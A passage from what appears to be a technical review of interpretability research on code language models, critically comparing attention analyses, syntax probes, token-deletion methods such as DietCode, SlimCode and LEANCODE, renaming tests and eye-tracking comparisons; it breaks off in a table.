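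Open weights let researchers measure attention, but doing so takes a lot of computing resources. The largest StarCoder2 model has 1,920 heads, so a 256-token input, the length Katzy and colleagues used, produces about 126 million attention weights. An 8,192-token input produces about 129 billion, although the causal mask sets nearly half of them to zero. Researchers therefore tend to shorten the input or record only some of the heads, and both choices can affect the scores.

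Some newer architectures also make attention weights less informative. A smaller hybrid that Li and Merrill studied has three recurrent layers for each attention layer, so attention weights describe only a quarter of the layers that pass information between tokens. With gated attention, a large weight may have no effect if the gate is nearly closed, so a score would have to take the gate into account. In the Differential Transformer, 41 percent of the weights on the beginning marker are negative, so the weights are no longer shares of a total. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that sinks move around in diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right, and often fall on white space or on placeholders for missing tokens. Leaving out the first position would therefore not remove these sinks.

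Li and Merrill avoid these problems by comparing how well two models predict each type of token, which requires only the probabilities the models assign to the real tokens. On text that repeats an earlier sequence of five tokens, a purely recurrent model did clearly worse than the two models with attention layers. This comparison shows what attention layers help a model do, but not which tokens they attend to.

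## What attention maps and internal vectors encode about program structure

A score by token type measures how much attention a token receives, but not where that attention comes from. The returned `content` in `readFile` would get the same score whether the attention came from `return`, which belongs to the same statement, or from a bracket in the signature. To find out whether a model represents relations between tokens, researchers compare its strongest attention weights with the links in a syntax tree or data-flow graph. They also test whether those links can be predicted from its internal vectors, usually by training a small classifier called a probe.

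### Comparing attention with the syntax tree

In 2022, *What Do They Capture?* applied both methods to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. It treats two tokens as related if they have the same parent in the syntax tree. For each attention head, it takes all the weights above 0.3 and calculates the fraction that connect related tokens:

$$p=\frac{\text{weights above 0.3 between related tokens}}{\text{all weights above 0.3}}$$

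Across 5,000 pieces of code, 67.25 percent of the strong attention weights in CodeBERT's best head, in layer 11, connected related tokens. The figure for GraphCodeBERT's best head was 59 percent. The researchers concluded that attention aligns strongly with syntax.

These figures are far above chance. The study doesn't count neighboring tokens as related, so a head can't score well just by attending to the next token. In `readFile`, 12 of the 171 pairs of tokens have the same parent, but only 5 of the 153 pairs that aren't neighbors do, or about 3 percent. However, 67 percent is the score of the best of 144 heads, and it doesn't measure how many related pairs that head misses.

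The same study also tried to rebuild the syntax tree without training a probe. Its algorithm splits the code between the two neighboring tokens whose attention patterns or vectors differ most, then splits each part in the same way. On Python code, the trees rebuilt from CodeBERT had an F1 of 45.4 against the real trees, and those from GraphCodeBERT had 51.3. A simple rule that always splits off the first remaining token scored 26.4. The models' scores are for the best combination of layer, head and distance measure, while the simple rule has no settings to choose from. This favors the models, but the gap is probably too large for it to be the whole explanation.

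### Links between syntactic tokens and identifiers

*A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* criticizes a threshold of 0.3 for discarding more than 99.5 percent of the attention weights. At that threshold, a head can have high precision (most of its strong weights connect related tokens) but very low recall (it misses most of the related pairs). Of the thresholds the researchers tried, 0.05 gave most heads the best balance between precision and recall.

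With this threshold, they analyzed 3,000 Python functions in models of 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters, including CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and the decoder-only CodeGen. They used the head with the best balance in each layer. None of these heads captured more than about 40 percent of the links in the syntax tree or about 55 percent of those in the data-flow graph.

The paper's objection about recall is sound, but another of its criticisms seems mistaken, namely that heads with high precision often just attend to the next token, which nearly always counts as related. If the earlier researchers excluded neighboring tokens, as they say they did, a head that attended only to the next token would score zero, so this can't explain the 67.25 percent.

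The paper's main claim is that models represent relations among syntactic tokens (keywords, operators and punctuation) and relations among identifiers, but not relations between the two groups. The next table applies this division to the 12 pairs in `readFile` that share a parent, counting `String` as an identifier.

| Kind of pair | Pairs in `readFile` |
|---|---|
| Two syntactic tokens | `(` and `)` in the signature, `(` and `)` in the call, `{` and `}`, `return` and `;` |
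| Two identifiers | `String` and `readFile`, `String` and `filename` |
| A syntactic token and an identifier | `String` and `;`, `content` and `=`, `(` and `filename`, `filename` and `)`, `return` and `content`, `content` and `;` |

If the claim holds for this method, the attention maps would lack the six links in the last row. They could link `return` to its semicolon but not to the variable it returns. They could still show the data flow from the parameter `filename` to the returned `content`, because those links connect identifiers.

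The evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence for low recall. The researchers count how many links they would have to add or delete to turn a head's attention map into the full syntax graph, and into a smaller graph with only the links between syntactic tokens. They reason that a map closer to the smaller graph lacks the links to identifiers. But the smaller graph is easier to match because it has fewer links. For `readFile`, a head with no strong weights would need 12 added links to match the full graph and only 4 to match the smaller one. Reporting recall separately for each row of the table would be a more direct test.

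Examining only one head per layer also misses links that other heads capture. Five of the six supposedly missing links in `readFile` connect neighboring tokens, so a head that always attends to the next token would capture all five. The paper shows such a head in CodeBERT. That head may capture these links only by following position, but later layers still receive the information. The conclusion that the model "fails to encode" a relation therefore depends on whether researchers examine one head or the whole layer.

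### Fine-tuned and larger models

*A Critical Study* also found that fine-tuned models represent fewer code relations than their pretrained versions, and that models with billions of parameters represent fewer than models with a few hundred million. The second finding is surprising because larger models usually write better code. *Less Is More* (2026) uses these results to explain why language models write unreliable queries for static-analysis tools.

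I trust the result on size less than the result on fine-tuning, because the method puts large decoders at a disadvantage. If an attention sink takes 83 percent of the attention weight, as in one layer of the 15-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, at most three other tokens can receive more than 0.05 each. A model that spreads syntactic relations over many heads also scores low when only its best head counts. The comparison also doesn't fully separate size from fine-tuning, since CodeRL, one of the larger models, is a version of CodeT5 trained further on code generation.

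Syntactic links may weaken after fine-tuning because restoring hidden brackets and keywords in pretraining requires detailed syntax, while a summarization model can lose some of this information without writing worse summaries. The weaker links would then reflect specialization rather than a defect.

### Reading relations from internal vectors

Two tokens' vectors may encode a relation that the attention weight between them doesn't show, because information can also travel through a third token or an earlier layer. Probing examines the vectors directly.

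*What Do They Capture?* used a structural probe, a method that John Hewitt and Christopher Manning developed for English. The probe learns a single matrix B that transforms the vectors h of the tokens. Training adjusts B so that the squared distance between two transformed vectors matches the number of steps between the tokens in the syntax tree:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

In `readFile`, the path from `return` up to the return statement and down to `content` has two steps, so the squared distance between the two tokens should be 2. Training changes only B and leaves the model's weights frozen.

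On Python code, the rank correlation between predicted and real distances was 0.85 in layer 5 of CodeBERT and 0.86 in layer 5 of GraphCodeBERT. It was already 0.60 for CodeBERT's input vectors, before any attention layer, so most of the correlation doesn't depend on the model combining information from different tokens. The improvement from 0.60 to 0.85 is therefore better evidence of learned structure than the 0.85 itself. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly questions whether the probe finds abstract grammar in natural language or relies on statistical shortcuts.

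*A Critical Study* groups pairs of vectors into clusters by their relation, without training a classifier, and checks whether new pairs fall near the right cluster. In one task, the clusters have to separate pairs by their distance in the tree. For example, `if` is two steps from `x` in `if x:` but three in `if x == y:`. The researchers conclude that the vectors don't contain enough information to distinguish identifier types or such small differences in syntax.

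An easier task is to predict only whether a keyword and an identifier have the same parent. Most pretrained models did this with an accuracy of 0.75 to 0.87. Although the baseline is unknown, this accuracy is hard to reconcile with the paper's broad claim that models fail to encode relations between syntactic tokens and identifiers. The paper's results better support the narrower claim that the vectors encode these relations only roughly. The same tasks also work on models without attention weights, and *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (2026) uses them to compare such a model with a transformer.

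Results also depend on the layer examined. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found that syntax was easiest to predict from the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Accuracy was lowest around layers 9 and 36 respectively, where renaming variables changed the vectors very little. The researchers suggest that these middle layers represent what an algorithm does rather than how the programmer wrote it. If so, a low syntax score in a middle layer could accompany a better representation of what the program does.

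### When the probe does the learning

Some probing results show mainly that a classifier can recognize words. In *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, Karmakar and Robbes (2021) trained linear probes to assign each token one of 20 labels from the syntax tree, a task on which guessing would be 5 percent accurate. The probe reached 89.45 percent accuracy with CodeBERT's vectors and 89.90 percent with those of the original BERT, which was trained on English text.

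The probe predicts each label from a single token, and many tokens nearly determine their label. BERT's vectors only have to distinguish tokens such as `return` and `int`, and the probe can learn which label goes with each. BERT can therefore do well on this probe without knowing Java syntax, which it probably didn't learn from English books. In the same study, training on code did help when the probe had to detect misspelled types such as `flaot`, with GraphCodeBERT reaching 97.20 percent and BERT 86.85 percent.

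A control task measures how much a probe can learn by itself. Researchers give each word an arbitrary label, such as A for every `return` and B for every `load`, and train the probe to predict these labels, which the model can't have learned in pretraining. If the probe does as well on them as on real token types, its accuracy on the real types is weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang raised this objection in 2019, and *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) repeats it for research on code.

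Testing a probe on words it didn't see in training is a better safeguard than the usual one of keeping the probe simple. A linear probe has less capacity to learn a task from scratch, but it can still memorize labels for common words. Karmakar and Robbes (2023) test on new words for keyword classes in *INSPECT*, where a probe might see `int` and `double` in training and then have to classify `float` and `short`. Their identifier task is to classify a single name, given without any surrounding code, as a package, class, method or variable. Java's capitalization conventions could provide much of the answer, so success wouldn't show that the model had used the syntax tree.

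### Present in the vectors but not necessarily used

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present, and the model may never use it. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both points with newer models: three Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B.

They probed for the role a variable plays in a program. A "gatherer" accumulates values, for instance, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far. In `readFile`, `content` is a "fixed value" because it never changes after the program sets it. The researchers labeled variables automatically and paired each example of a role with a similar variable without that role. The probes' average precision was 0.90, compared with 0.50 for random ranking. Replacing the variable's name with a neutral one barely affected how well the probes ranked the examples, so they didn't rely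 only on names like `total` or `max`.

The surrounding text still explains much of this success. For the most-wanted holder, a classifier that saw only short character sequences from the code scored 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the probes. The researchers therefore also edited programs so that a variable lost its role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81 to 88 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for the text classifier. Yet at their normal cutoff, the probes still assigned the old role to about 70 percent of the edited variables, which shows that much of their score depends on code the edit didn't change.

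The probes' results also depended on which token's vector they used. In one of the layers tested, they ranked the edited programs little better than chance from the variable's own vector (50 to 59 percent), but reached 79 to 92 percent from the vector at the end of the statement. In a decoder, the variable's vector can't include information about a call that comes after it. This gives some support to the idea that the vectors at semicolons summarize the preceding statement, but it doesn't show that the model uses the summary when processing later tokens.

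Vasson and colleagues tested whether they could control a variable's role by changing the vectors while the models wrote programs. The changes often altered the roles of variables but also broke the code. When the programs still passed their tests, the changes had no clear advantage over random ones. The probes' accuracy therefore can't establish that the models use roles, though they still might, since the interventions may have been too crude to show it.

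The same gap exists in natural language. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that how well probes recover syntax from a model doesn't predict how well the model handles grammar, even for subject-verb agreement. Interventions on attention heads give mixed results. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) found that changing heads specialized in syntax had more effect than changing random heads on only one of two measures.

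### Agreement and conflict with scores by token type

Sharma and Fard found that identifiers attend mostly to other identifiers and very little to keywords. This fits the evidence on relations, which suggests that links between identifiers and keywords are weak, though part of the pattern arises because identifiers are so common.

In summarization, method names receive the most attention per token and punctuation receives little, which conflicts with the idea that a high score marks a token as structurally important. The name `readFile` shares a parent with only one other token, while the semicolon after `return content` shares a parent with two. The high score of method names must come from something other than the number of syntactic links, such as their meaning or position.

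The conflict is greatest for `if`. Zhang and colleagues interpret its low score as evidence of a weak understanding of program structure, but CodeBERT's attention and vectors both contain enough structure to rebuild part of the syntax tree. However, the clustering results suggest that CodeBERT represents finer differences in syntax imprecisely.

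## Experiments that delete or rename tokens

To learn which information a model uses, researchers have to change the model or its input and measure the effect on the output. They have altered attention weights, deleted tokens and renamed identifiers. The first experiments altered attention weights in models that process English text, and started a dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions.

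### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) propose that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace mainly tested BiLSTMs with a single layer of attention on top. A BiLSTM is an older type of network that reads a text in both directions.

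For the first condition, they compared attention with the gradient, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, and with leave-one-out, which is the change in the output when a word is deleted. They measured agreement using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the average tau was about 0.37 between attention and gradients and 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts, all the averages were below 0.15.

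To test the second condition, they kept the trained model fixed and searched for very different attention weights that gave nearly the same output. In one negative review, the model attended to the word "waste", but putting more weight on "was" instead produced the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

This happens partly because a BiLSTM mixes information between words before it applies attention, so the vector at "was" can already contain information about "waste". With an encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Transformers for code also mix information between tokens, in every layer, so the weaker BiLSTM result probably applies better to them.

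Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlation but objected to the altered weights, which Jain and Wallace had chosen separately for each text rather than taken from a trained model. A two-class model also reduces a whole review, 179 words on average, to one number, so many sets of weights can be expected to give the same answer. Attention could still be one valid explanation among several.

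They also checked whether the models needed attention. Making all the attention weights equal lowered the F1 score from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews and from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. If equal weights work almost as well, finding other weights that also work reveals little about attention.

Next, they gave the trained model's attention weights to a simpler network that saw each word without its context. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, the simpler network scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. It scored only 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently, but on anemia records these weights did as well as the originals.

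I think both sides are partly right.

 

Attention weights contain information about which words tend to matter for a task, so they are suited to averages by token type. They are much less reliable for explaining why a model made a particular prediction.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) also supports caution about single predictions. It examined how language models handle instructions not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, attention at the moment of the decision did not separate failures from successes. The forbidden word received 1.1 percent of the attention when the model failed and 1.2 percent when it succeeded, while "Do not" received 0.6 percent in both.

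### Weighting attention by what it carries

Attention weights also leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, as the semicolon with a zero value vector showed in the first worked example. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure that includes it. Ignoring constant terms, the output of an attention layer at position i is a sum over heads h and tokens j:

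$$y_i=\sum_h\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{h}\,f^{h}(x_j),\qquad f^{h}(x_j)=x_jW_V^{h}W_O^{h}$$

Here α is the attention weight, W_V produces the value vector, and W_O is the part of the layer's output matrix that belongs to the head. The weighted norm is the length of one term in this sum:

$$\lVert\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)\rVert=\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

In the worked example, `content` had a weight of 0.665 and `load` had 0.245. If f(x) is the value vector, their weighted norms are 0.665 and 0.490, because the vector of `load` is twice as long as that of `content`. The semicolon had a weight of 0.090, but its weighted norm is zero.

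Saad and Sharma applied this measure to CodeBERT on Java and Python. The special tokens at the start and end of the input scored higher than any type of code token by attention weight, but lower than identifiers and what the study calls special symbols by weighted norm. They therefore behave like attention sinks. The order of the other token types stayed much the same, so published rankings of code tokens may still hold under the weighted norm.

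Saad and Sharma also report that the weighted norms agree better with the syntax tree than the weights do. In the best head of layer 2, 83.4 percent of the strong connections by norm were between tokens with the same parent, compared with 54.8 percent by weight. This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because they rescaled the norms to between 0 and 1 and seem to have kept the threshold of 0.3 used for the weights. The same threshold can select far fewer connections under one measure than under the other, and a smaller selection can more easily reach a high percentage.

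The weighted norm also ignores direction, so two tokens can both have large norms even if their vectors cancel each other out. The norm measures only how much a token adds to one layer. Researchers have to change the input or the model to show whether the final output depends on that token.

### Deleting the tokens that receive little attention

Zhang and colleagues developed DietCode to save computing time, but it also tests whether attention identifies the tokens that matter most for a model's performance. If it does, deleting the tokens with the least attention should reduce performance less than deleting tokens at random.

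DietCode first chooses which statements to keep by solving a knapsack problem, which means finding the set with the highest total value that fits within a length limit. A statement's value depends on the average attention its category receives, multiplied by the statement's length so that short statements aren't always favored. The limit is the target length plus the length of the longest statement. DietCode then deletes single tokens from the lowest-scoring statements until it reaches the target.

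Their longer version of `readFile` has 118 tokens, and the target is 60. The first step leaves 77 tokens, and the second removes 17 more. The shortened code keeps the signature, the calls that read the file, and `return content`, but it no longer compiles because the declaration of `content` is gone.

CodeBERT was fine-tuned and tested on the shortened code, with inputs limited to about 60 percent of the original length. The table compares deletion based on attention with random deletion and with a rule that keeps the most common tokens.

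| Task and measure | Full input | Attention | Random | Common tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java search, MRR | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Python search, MRR | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Java summarization, BLEU | 18.95 | 17.29 | 15.63 | 16.13 |
| Python summarization, BLEU | 19.04 | 17.08 | 16.04 | 16.55 |

Attention beats chance in every case, but only by 0.01 in Python search. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because Python has fewer brackets, which makes attention more even across tokens. This explanation fits poorly with their finding that attention differs more between statement types in Python than in Java, with a standard deviation more than three times as large.

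The comparison with random deletion is also not quite fair, because DietCode deletes many whole statements while random deletion removes tokens scattered throughout the code. Deleting whole statements at random would be a better control. Choosing statements by attention, without the second step, gave an MRR of about 0.68 in Java search, no better than deleting random tokens.

The 60 percent figure mainly describes the input limit, which Zhang and colleagues lowered from 200 to 120 tokens for search and from 256 to 150 for summarization. If the algorithm works as printed, it doesn't shorten functions that are already below the limit. The average Java function in these datasets has only 100 to 113 tokens, so the differences in the table probably come from a minority of long functions. Cutting off the end of long functions would be an obvious baseline, since it always keeps the signature, but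 Zhang and colleagues don't report it.

### Deleting one type of token at a time

In *Natural Is the Best*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) deleted all tokens of one type from the Java training and test data, fine-tuned CodeBERT and CodeT5 on what remained, and measured the loss in performance. They also deleted random tokens in steps of 10 percent. The bracketed figures in the next table are the approximate losses from randomly deleting the same share of tokens, interpolated between these steps. For symbols, the bracketed figures are the losses from randomly deleting 50 percent of tokens.

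| Type deleted | Share of tokens: search, summarization | Loss in search, MRR | Loss in summarization, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method signature | 16%, 11% | 0.094 (0.044) | 2.72 (1.25) |
| Identifiers | 15%, 16% | 0.093 (0.044) | 0.71 (1.33) |
| Method invocations | 37%, 35% | 0.061 (0.090) | 0.41 (2.04) |
| Control structures | 12%, 16% | 0.028 (0.039) | 0.01 (1.34) |
| Symbols | 51%, 52% | 0.021 (0.132) | 0.11 (3.52) |

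These are the results for CodeBERT, which scored 0.743 in search and 18.58 in summarization with the full code. CodeT5 shows a similar pattern.

"Identifiers" has a narrower meaning here than in most attention studies. Wang and colleagues counted only names that the parser labels as expressions, such as the `content` in `return content`, and not the name of the method, so the row is mostly about variables. These identifiers make up about 16 percent of the tokens in the summarization data, whereas all names together made up 34 percent when Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues counted them in almost the same functions.

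In summarization, the results agree with the per-token attention scores at both ends of the ranking. Removing the signature reduces performance by far the most, and method names received the most attention per token. Keywords received the least, and deleting the control structures, including their conditions, barely affects performance.

Total attention is a much worse guide to how much deleting a kind of token hurts performance. In summarization, almost half of CodeBERT's attention went to "other" tokens, mostly punctuation and operators. Yet deleting the symbols, which make up more than half of all tokens, lowered BLEU by only 0.11.

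Fine-tuning a model on code without brackets tests whether the remaining tokens contain enough information for the task. It doesn't prove that the original model ignored brackets, because a model trained on normal code might use them heavily and still learn to manage without them.

Retraining also explains why deleting most token types does less damage than deleting tokens at random. A model can get used to code that never contains brackets, but it can't predict which tokens random deletion will remove. In summarization, deleting 10 percent of the tokens at random lowers BLEU by 1.23, and deleting 20 percent lowers it by only 1.40. Much of the damage seems to come from the irregular gaps, so beating random deletion is easy for any method that deletes tokens in a regular way.

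### Fixed rules against averaged attention

Wang and colleagues used these results to build SlimCode, which shortens code without using attention. It gives each type of token a fixed rank. Signature tokens rank highest, followed by identifiers in control structures and calls, while symbols and tokens outside the named types are removed first.

SlimCode did better than DietCode at every length they tested. The table shows CodeBERT's results.

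| Reduction in length | Search, MRR: SlimCode, DietCode | Summarization, BLEU: SlimCode, DietCode |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.740, 0.702 | 18.56, 17.68 |
| 20% | 0.721, 0.686 | 18.29, 17.94 |
| 30% | 0.734, 0.693 | 18.62, 17.73 |
| 40% | 0.733, 0.679 | 18.41, 17.53 |
| 50% | 0.719, 0.651 | 18.63, 17.67 |

With a 50 percent reduction, SlimCode's BLEU is slightly above the 18.58 that CodeBERT scored with the full code, again because of the input limit. The reduction lowers the limit for summarization from 256 to 128 tokens, and the average function has about 100, so SlimCode leaves most functions unchanged. In long functions, deleting brackets near the start also makes room for useful tokens that the limit would otherwise cut off.

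DietCode's BLEU is almost the same whether 10 or 50 percent of tokens are deleted, which is odd if the deletions cause its losses. Some other part of its processing may lower the score by a fixed amount. For example, Zhang and colleagues replace every string constant with the same generic token, which could remove words that a summary needs. If Wang and colleagues kept this step when they tested DietCode, part of SlimCode's lead in summarization does not come from which tokens it deletes.

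Their stronger argument against DietCode is that average attention is inconsistent between models. They listed the 1,000 tokens with the highest average attention in CodeBERT and in CodeT5. The rank correlation between the lists was only 0.43, although deleting a given type of token had similar effects on both models. Limiting the lists to top tokens makes a low correlation more likely, but the result still suggests that the average attention a token string receives depends heavily on the model.

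### Task-specific attention in LEANCODE

Some attention may still be informative, even though DietCode's single average per token performed poorly. *LEANCODE* averages each token's attention separately for each kind of statement, using CLS attention for search and encoder-decoder attention for summarization.

Its evaluation also differs from the earlier ones in that the researchers fine-tuned the models on complete code and shortened only the test functions, each by the stated percentage. In each cell, the first figure is for CodeBERT and the second for CodeT5.

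| Tokens deleted | Search, MRR: DietCode | SlimCode | LEANCODE | Summarization, BLEU: DietCode | SlimCode | LEANCODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.663 / 0.699 | 0.731 / 0.738 | 0.728 / 0.743 | 16.44 / 17.27 | 17.86 / 20.01 | 18.08 / 20.32 |
| 20% | 0.598 / 0.669 | 0.726 / 0.733 | 0.719 / 0.736 | 15.68 / 16.48 | 17.35 / 18.68 | 17.73 / 20.18 |
| 30% | 0.529 / 0.624 | 0.700 / 0.723 | 0.716 / 0.724 | 15.05 / 15.74 | 16.80 / 18.74 | 17.23 / 19.82 |
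| 40% | 0.502 / 0.602 | 0.632 / 0.679 | 0.697 / 0.714 | 14.66 / 15.11 | 15.95 / 16.35 | 16.71 / 19.27 |
| 50% | 0.429 / 0.561 | 0.594 / 0.641 | 0.688 / 0.706 | 14.23 / 14.27 | 15.28 / 14.53 | 16.24 / 18.46 |

With complete test functions, the models scored about 0.726 and 0.747 in search, and 18.25 and 20.55 in summarization. SlimCode's score of 18.68 at 20 percent is probably a misprint, because the published percentage loss implies 19.68.

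LEANCODE's lead is largest when it deletes many tokens. When the methods delete only 10 or 20 percent, SlimCode does slightly better on code search with CodeBERT, so a rule that deletes mostly punctuation is as good as attention for choosing the first fifth of the tokens to delete.

The researchers say that SlimCode's performance declines sharply once it deletes more than 30 percent of tokens because its eight ranks can't separate important tokens from one another. Another possible explanation is that the model wasn't retrained on the shortened code. Wang and colleagues found that symbols and unclassified tokens can make up more than 95 percent of what SlimCode deletes. When they deleted all symbols and retrained CodeBERT, its search score fell by only 3 percent. Without retraining, the score falls by 18 percent when SlimCode deletes half the tokens. Much of that larger loss may occur because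 the model wasn't trained on code without brackets.

All the methods produce unnatural code, but in different ways. One of LEANCODE's shortened versions reduces the line `if (n == 0) return Y0 (x);` to `if(n) return Y0(x);`, and another reduces it to `() return Y0();`. The first reads like ordinary Java but reverses the condition. A model that performs well on it may not depend on the condition, or may fail to detect that it changed.

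A further experiment tested LEANCODE's attention scores separately from its deletion algorithm by combining them with DietCode's way of deleting tokens. With half the tokens deleted, this raised CodeBERT's search score from 0.429 to 0.682. The complete LEANCODE method reached 0.688, so nearly all of the improvement came from the attention scores. In CodeBERT summarization, the combination had a higher BLEU than LEANCODE (16.73 against 16.24), which contradicts the LEANCODE researchers' claim that their deletion algorithm is much better.

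The result is good evidence that LEANCODE's scores are more informative than DietCode's, but it doesn't show why, because LEANCODE uses a different kind of attention, only the last layer, fine-tuned models and separate averages for each kind of statement. The separate averages alone might explain much of the gain, because they give signature tokens high scores, as SlimCode does by rule. Applying separate averages to DietCode's self-attention would show how much the kind of attention adds.

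The experiment doesn't test whether a model's attention to one function explains its output for that function, so it doesn't settle the dispute over single predictions either. LEANCODE looks up average scores from the training data and never uses the model's attention to the function being shortened. Its developers rejected that option because the model would have to process the whole function first, which would save no time. The results do show that attention can identify tokens that usually matter for a task.

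### Deletion with GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Both groups also tested larger models, without training them on shortened code. Wang and colleagues showed GPT-4 400 pairs of code and text, half of them matching, and asked whether each pair matched. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. GPT-4 was right for 85 percent of pairs with complete code, 70 percent without signatures, 66 percent without identifiers and 65 percent without control structures. Removing signatures no longer lowered accuracy the most, which weakens the claim that the importance of token types is the same for every model.

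Other results from this test are hard to trust. GPT-4's score fell from 85 percent to 74 percent when SlimCode deleted 40 percent of the tokens, but rose to 87 percent when it deleted half. With 400 pairs, the standard error is about 2 points, so chance could explain the difference between 85 and 87, but not the one between 74 and 87.

*LEANCODE* used CodeT5's attention to shorten code for GPT-4o and told the model that the code was incomplete. GPT-4o was right in 82 percent of cases with complete code. With half the tokens deleted, it was right in 78 percent of cases using DietCode, 76 percent using SlimCode and 81 percent using LEANCODE. The choice of which tokens to delete mattered far less than it did for CodeBERT. GPT-4o is the stronger model and may infer the missing code by itself, and the warning in the prompt may also help. Testing GPT-4o with and without the warning could separate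 these two effects.

### Renaming and the meaning of names

Deleting an identifier removes more than its meaning. If `content` disappears from `readFile`, the model also loses the link between the line that loads the file and the line that returns it, and `return ;` is no longer valid in this method. Renaming avoids these problems:

```java
String m1(String v1) {
    String v2 = load(v1);
    return v2;
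}
```

This version behaves exactly like the original as long as other code calls the method by its new name. It keeps every link between variables and removes only what the names reveal about the code's purpose. A researcher could also call the method `writeFile`, which keeps the behavior but gives the model false information.

Whether a drop in accuracy is a flaw depends on the task. In summarization and search, a good name is evidence of what the programmer intended, and people rely on it too. A less specific summary of `m1` is therefore reasonable, especially if the model can't see the body of `load`. When the task is to predict what a program returns, consistently renaming its methods and variables doesn't change the correct answer. A model that does worse after such a change was relying on names where it should have followed the code.

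Misleading names provide a clearer test for summarization. If a method that loads a file and returns its contents is renamed to suggest that it writes one, and the model's summary says it writes a file, the model has relied on the name rather than the code. CodeBERT summarized a Python method called `file`, which reads a file, as "Write a file". This shows that it can ignore the body even when the name contains no misleading verb, though one example can't show how often this happens.

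The pruning studies don't test renaming, and their deletion results can't substitute for such a test. Removing identifiers lowers CodeBERT's search score by 0.093, but the drop could come from losing meaningful words that match the query, losing the links between variables, or both. Wang and colleagues suggest that deleting code details can help GPT-4 because badly chosen names sometimes mislead it. Renaming only the badly named variables would test this directly.

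Attention scores can't replace a renaming test, since method names scored highest for CodeBERT even in the refinement data, where they are generic. A high score for method names therefore doesn't show whether a model uses their meaning.

Vasson and colleagues found that probes on newer models could still identify a variable's role when it had a neutral name, but this doesn't show that the models write equally good summaries or programs without informative names.

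A renaming experiment also needs a control for the effect of changing a name at all, because a new name may split into different subwords, which Li and colleagues found can change a prediction on its own. Researchers could replace each name with an equally informative synonym, such as `loadFile` for `readFile`, and subtract the effect of that change from the effect of a neutral or misleading name. If they also recorded attention for each version, they could see whether a model that attends more to a method's name is more easily misled by it.

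## How model attention compares with where programmers look

A programmer who recognizes a bubble sort looks at the comparison and the swap, so a model that attends mainly to the indentation seems suspect. Several research groups have therefore recorded which parts of a program people look at during a task and compared them with a model's attention on the same code. The reported agreement ranges from moderate to none, and much of this variation comes from how the researchers measured human and model attention.

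### Recording human attention

An eye tracker records many times a second where on the screen a person is looking. Software then finds the fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot for at least a tenth of a second, and assigns each one to the token displayed there. Researchers count each token's fixations or add up their durations.

Unblurring records where programmers look without an eye tracker. A web page shows the code blurred, briefly reveals the tokens around the mouse pointer, and logs what each person reveals. Other researchers ask people to mark the important words, which records what they judge important rather than where they look. These methods can disagree about the same token. A programmer may spend a long time on an unfamiliar name because it is hard to read, and only glance at a `return` that she would mark as important.

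Programmers also differ from one another in where they look. *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (Su and McMillan, 2026) compared each programmer's gaze with that of the other participants in three eye-tracking studies. The average correlation was 0.53 and 0.38 in two studies where people described Java methods, and 0.21 in a study where they searched for bugs in C programs. A model that correlates with programmers at 0.4 may therefore agree with them as well as another programmer would.

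### A worked comparison

Many studies use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table shows an example of it for five words of `readFile`, with invented figures.

| Word | Share of gaze time | Rank | Model attention | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readFile` | 30% | 1 | 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
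| `load` | 25% | 2 | 0.05 | 5 | 9 |
| `filename` | 20% | 3 | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| `content` | 15% | 4 | 0.10 | 4 | 0 |
| `return` | 10% | 5 | 0.20 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 14. For n words without ties, the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 14}{5\times 24}=0.30$$

If the programmer and the model both ignore the nine punctuation tokens, those tokens tie for last place in both rankings. Including them raises the correlation to about 0.96, although the programmer and the model still disagree about `load`. If the model attended heavily to punctuation while the programmer ignored it, including these tokens would lower the correlation. Two studies can therefore report very different levels of agreement if only one of them includes punctuation.

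### Developers and small models in 2021

Paltenghi and Pradel showed 91 people the blurred bodies of 250 Java methods and asked them to work out each method's missing name. They collected 1,508 records of which parts of the code people unblurred. A convolutional network (CNN) and a small transformer did the same task. Each model had regular attention, which helps build its internal vectors, and copy attention, which selects input tokens to copy into the answer.

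| Attention | Correlation with developers, all methods | Methods the model named fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, regular | 0.08 | 0.24 |
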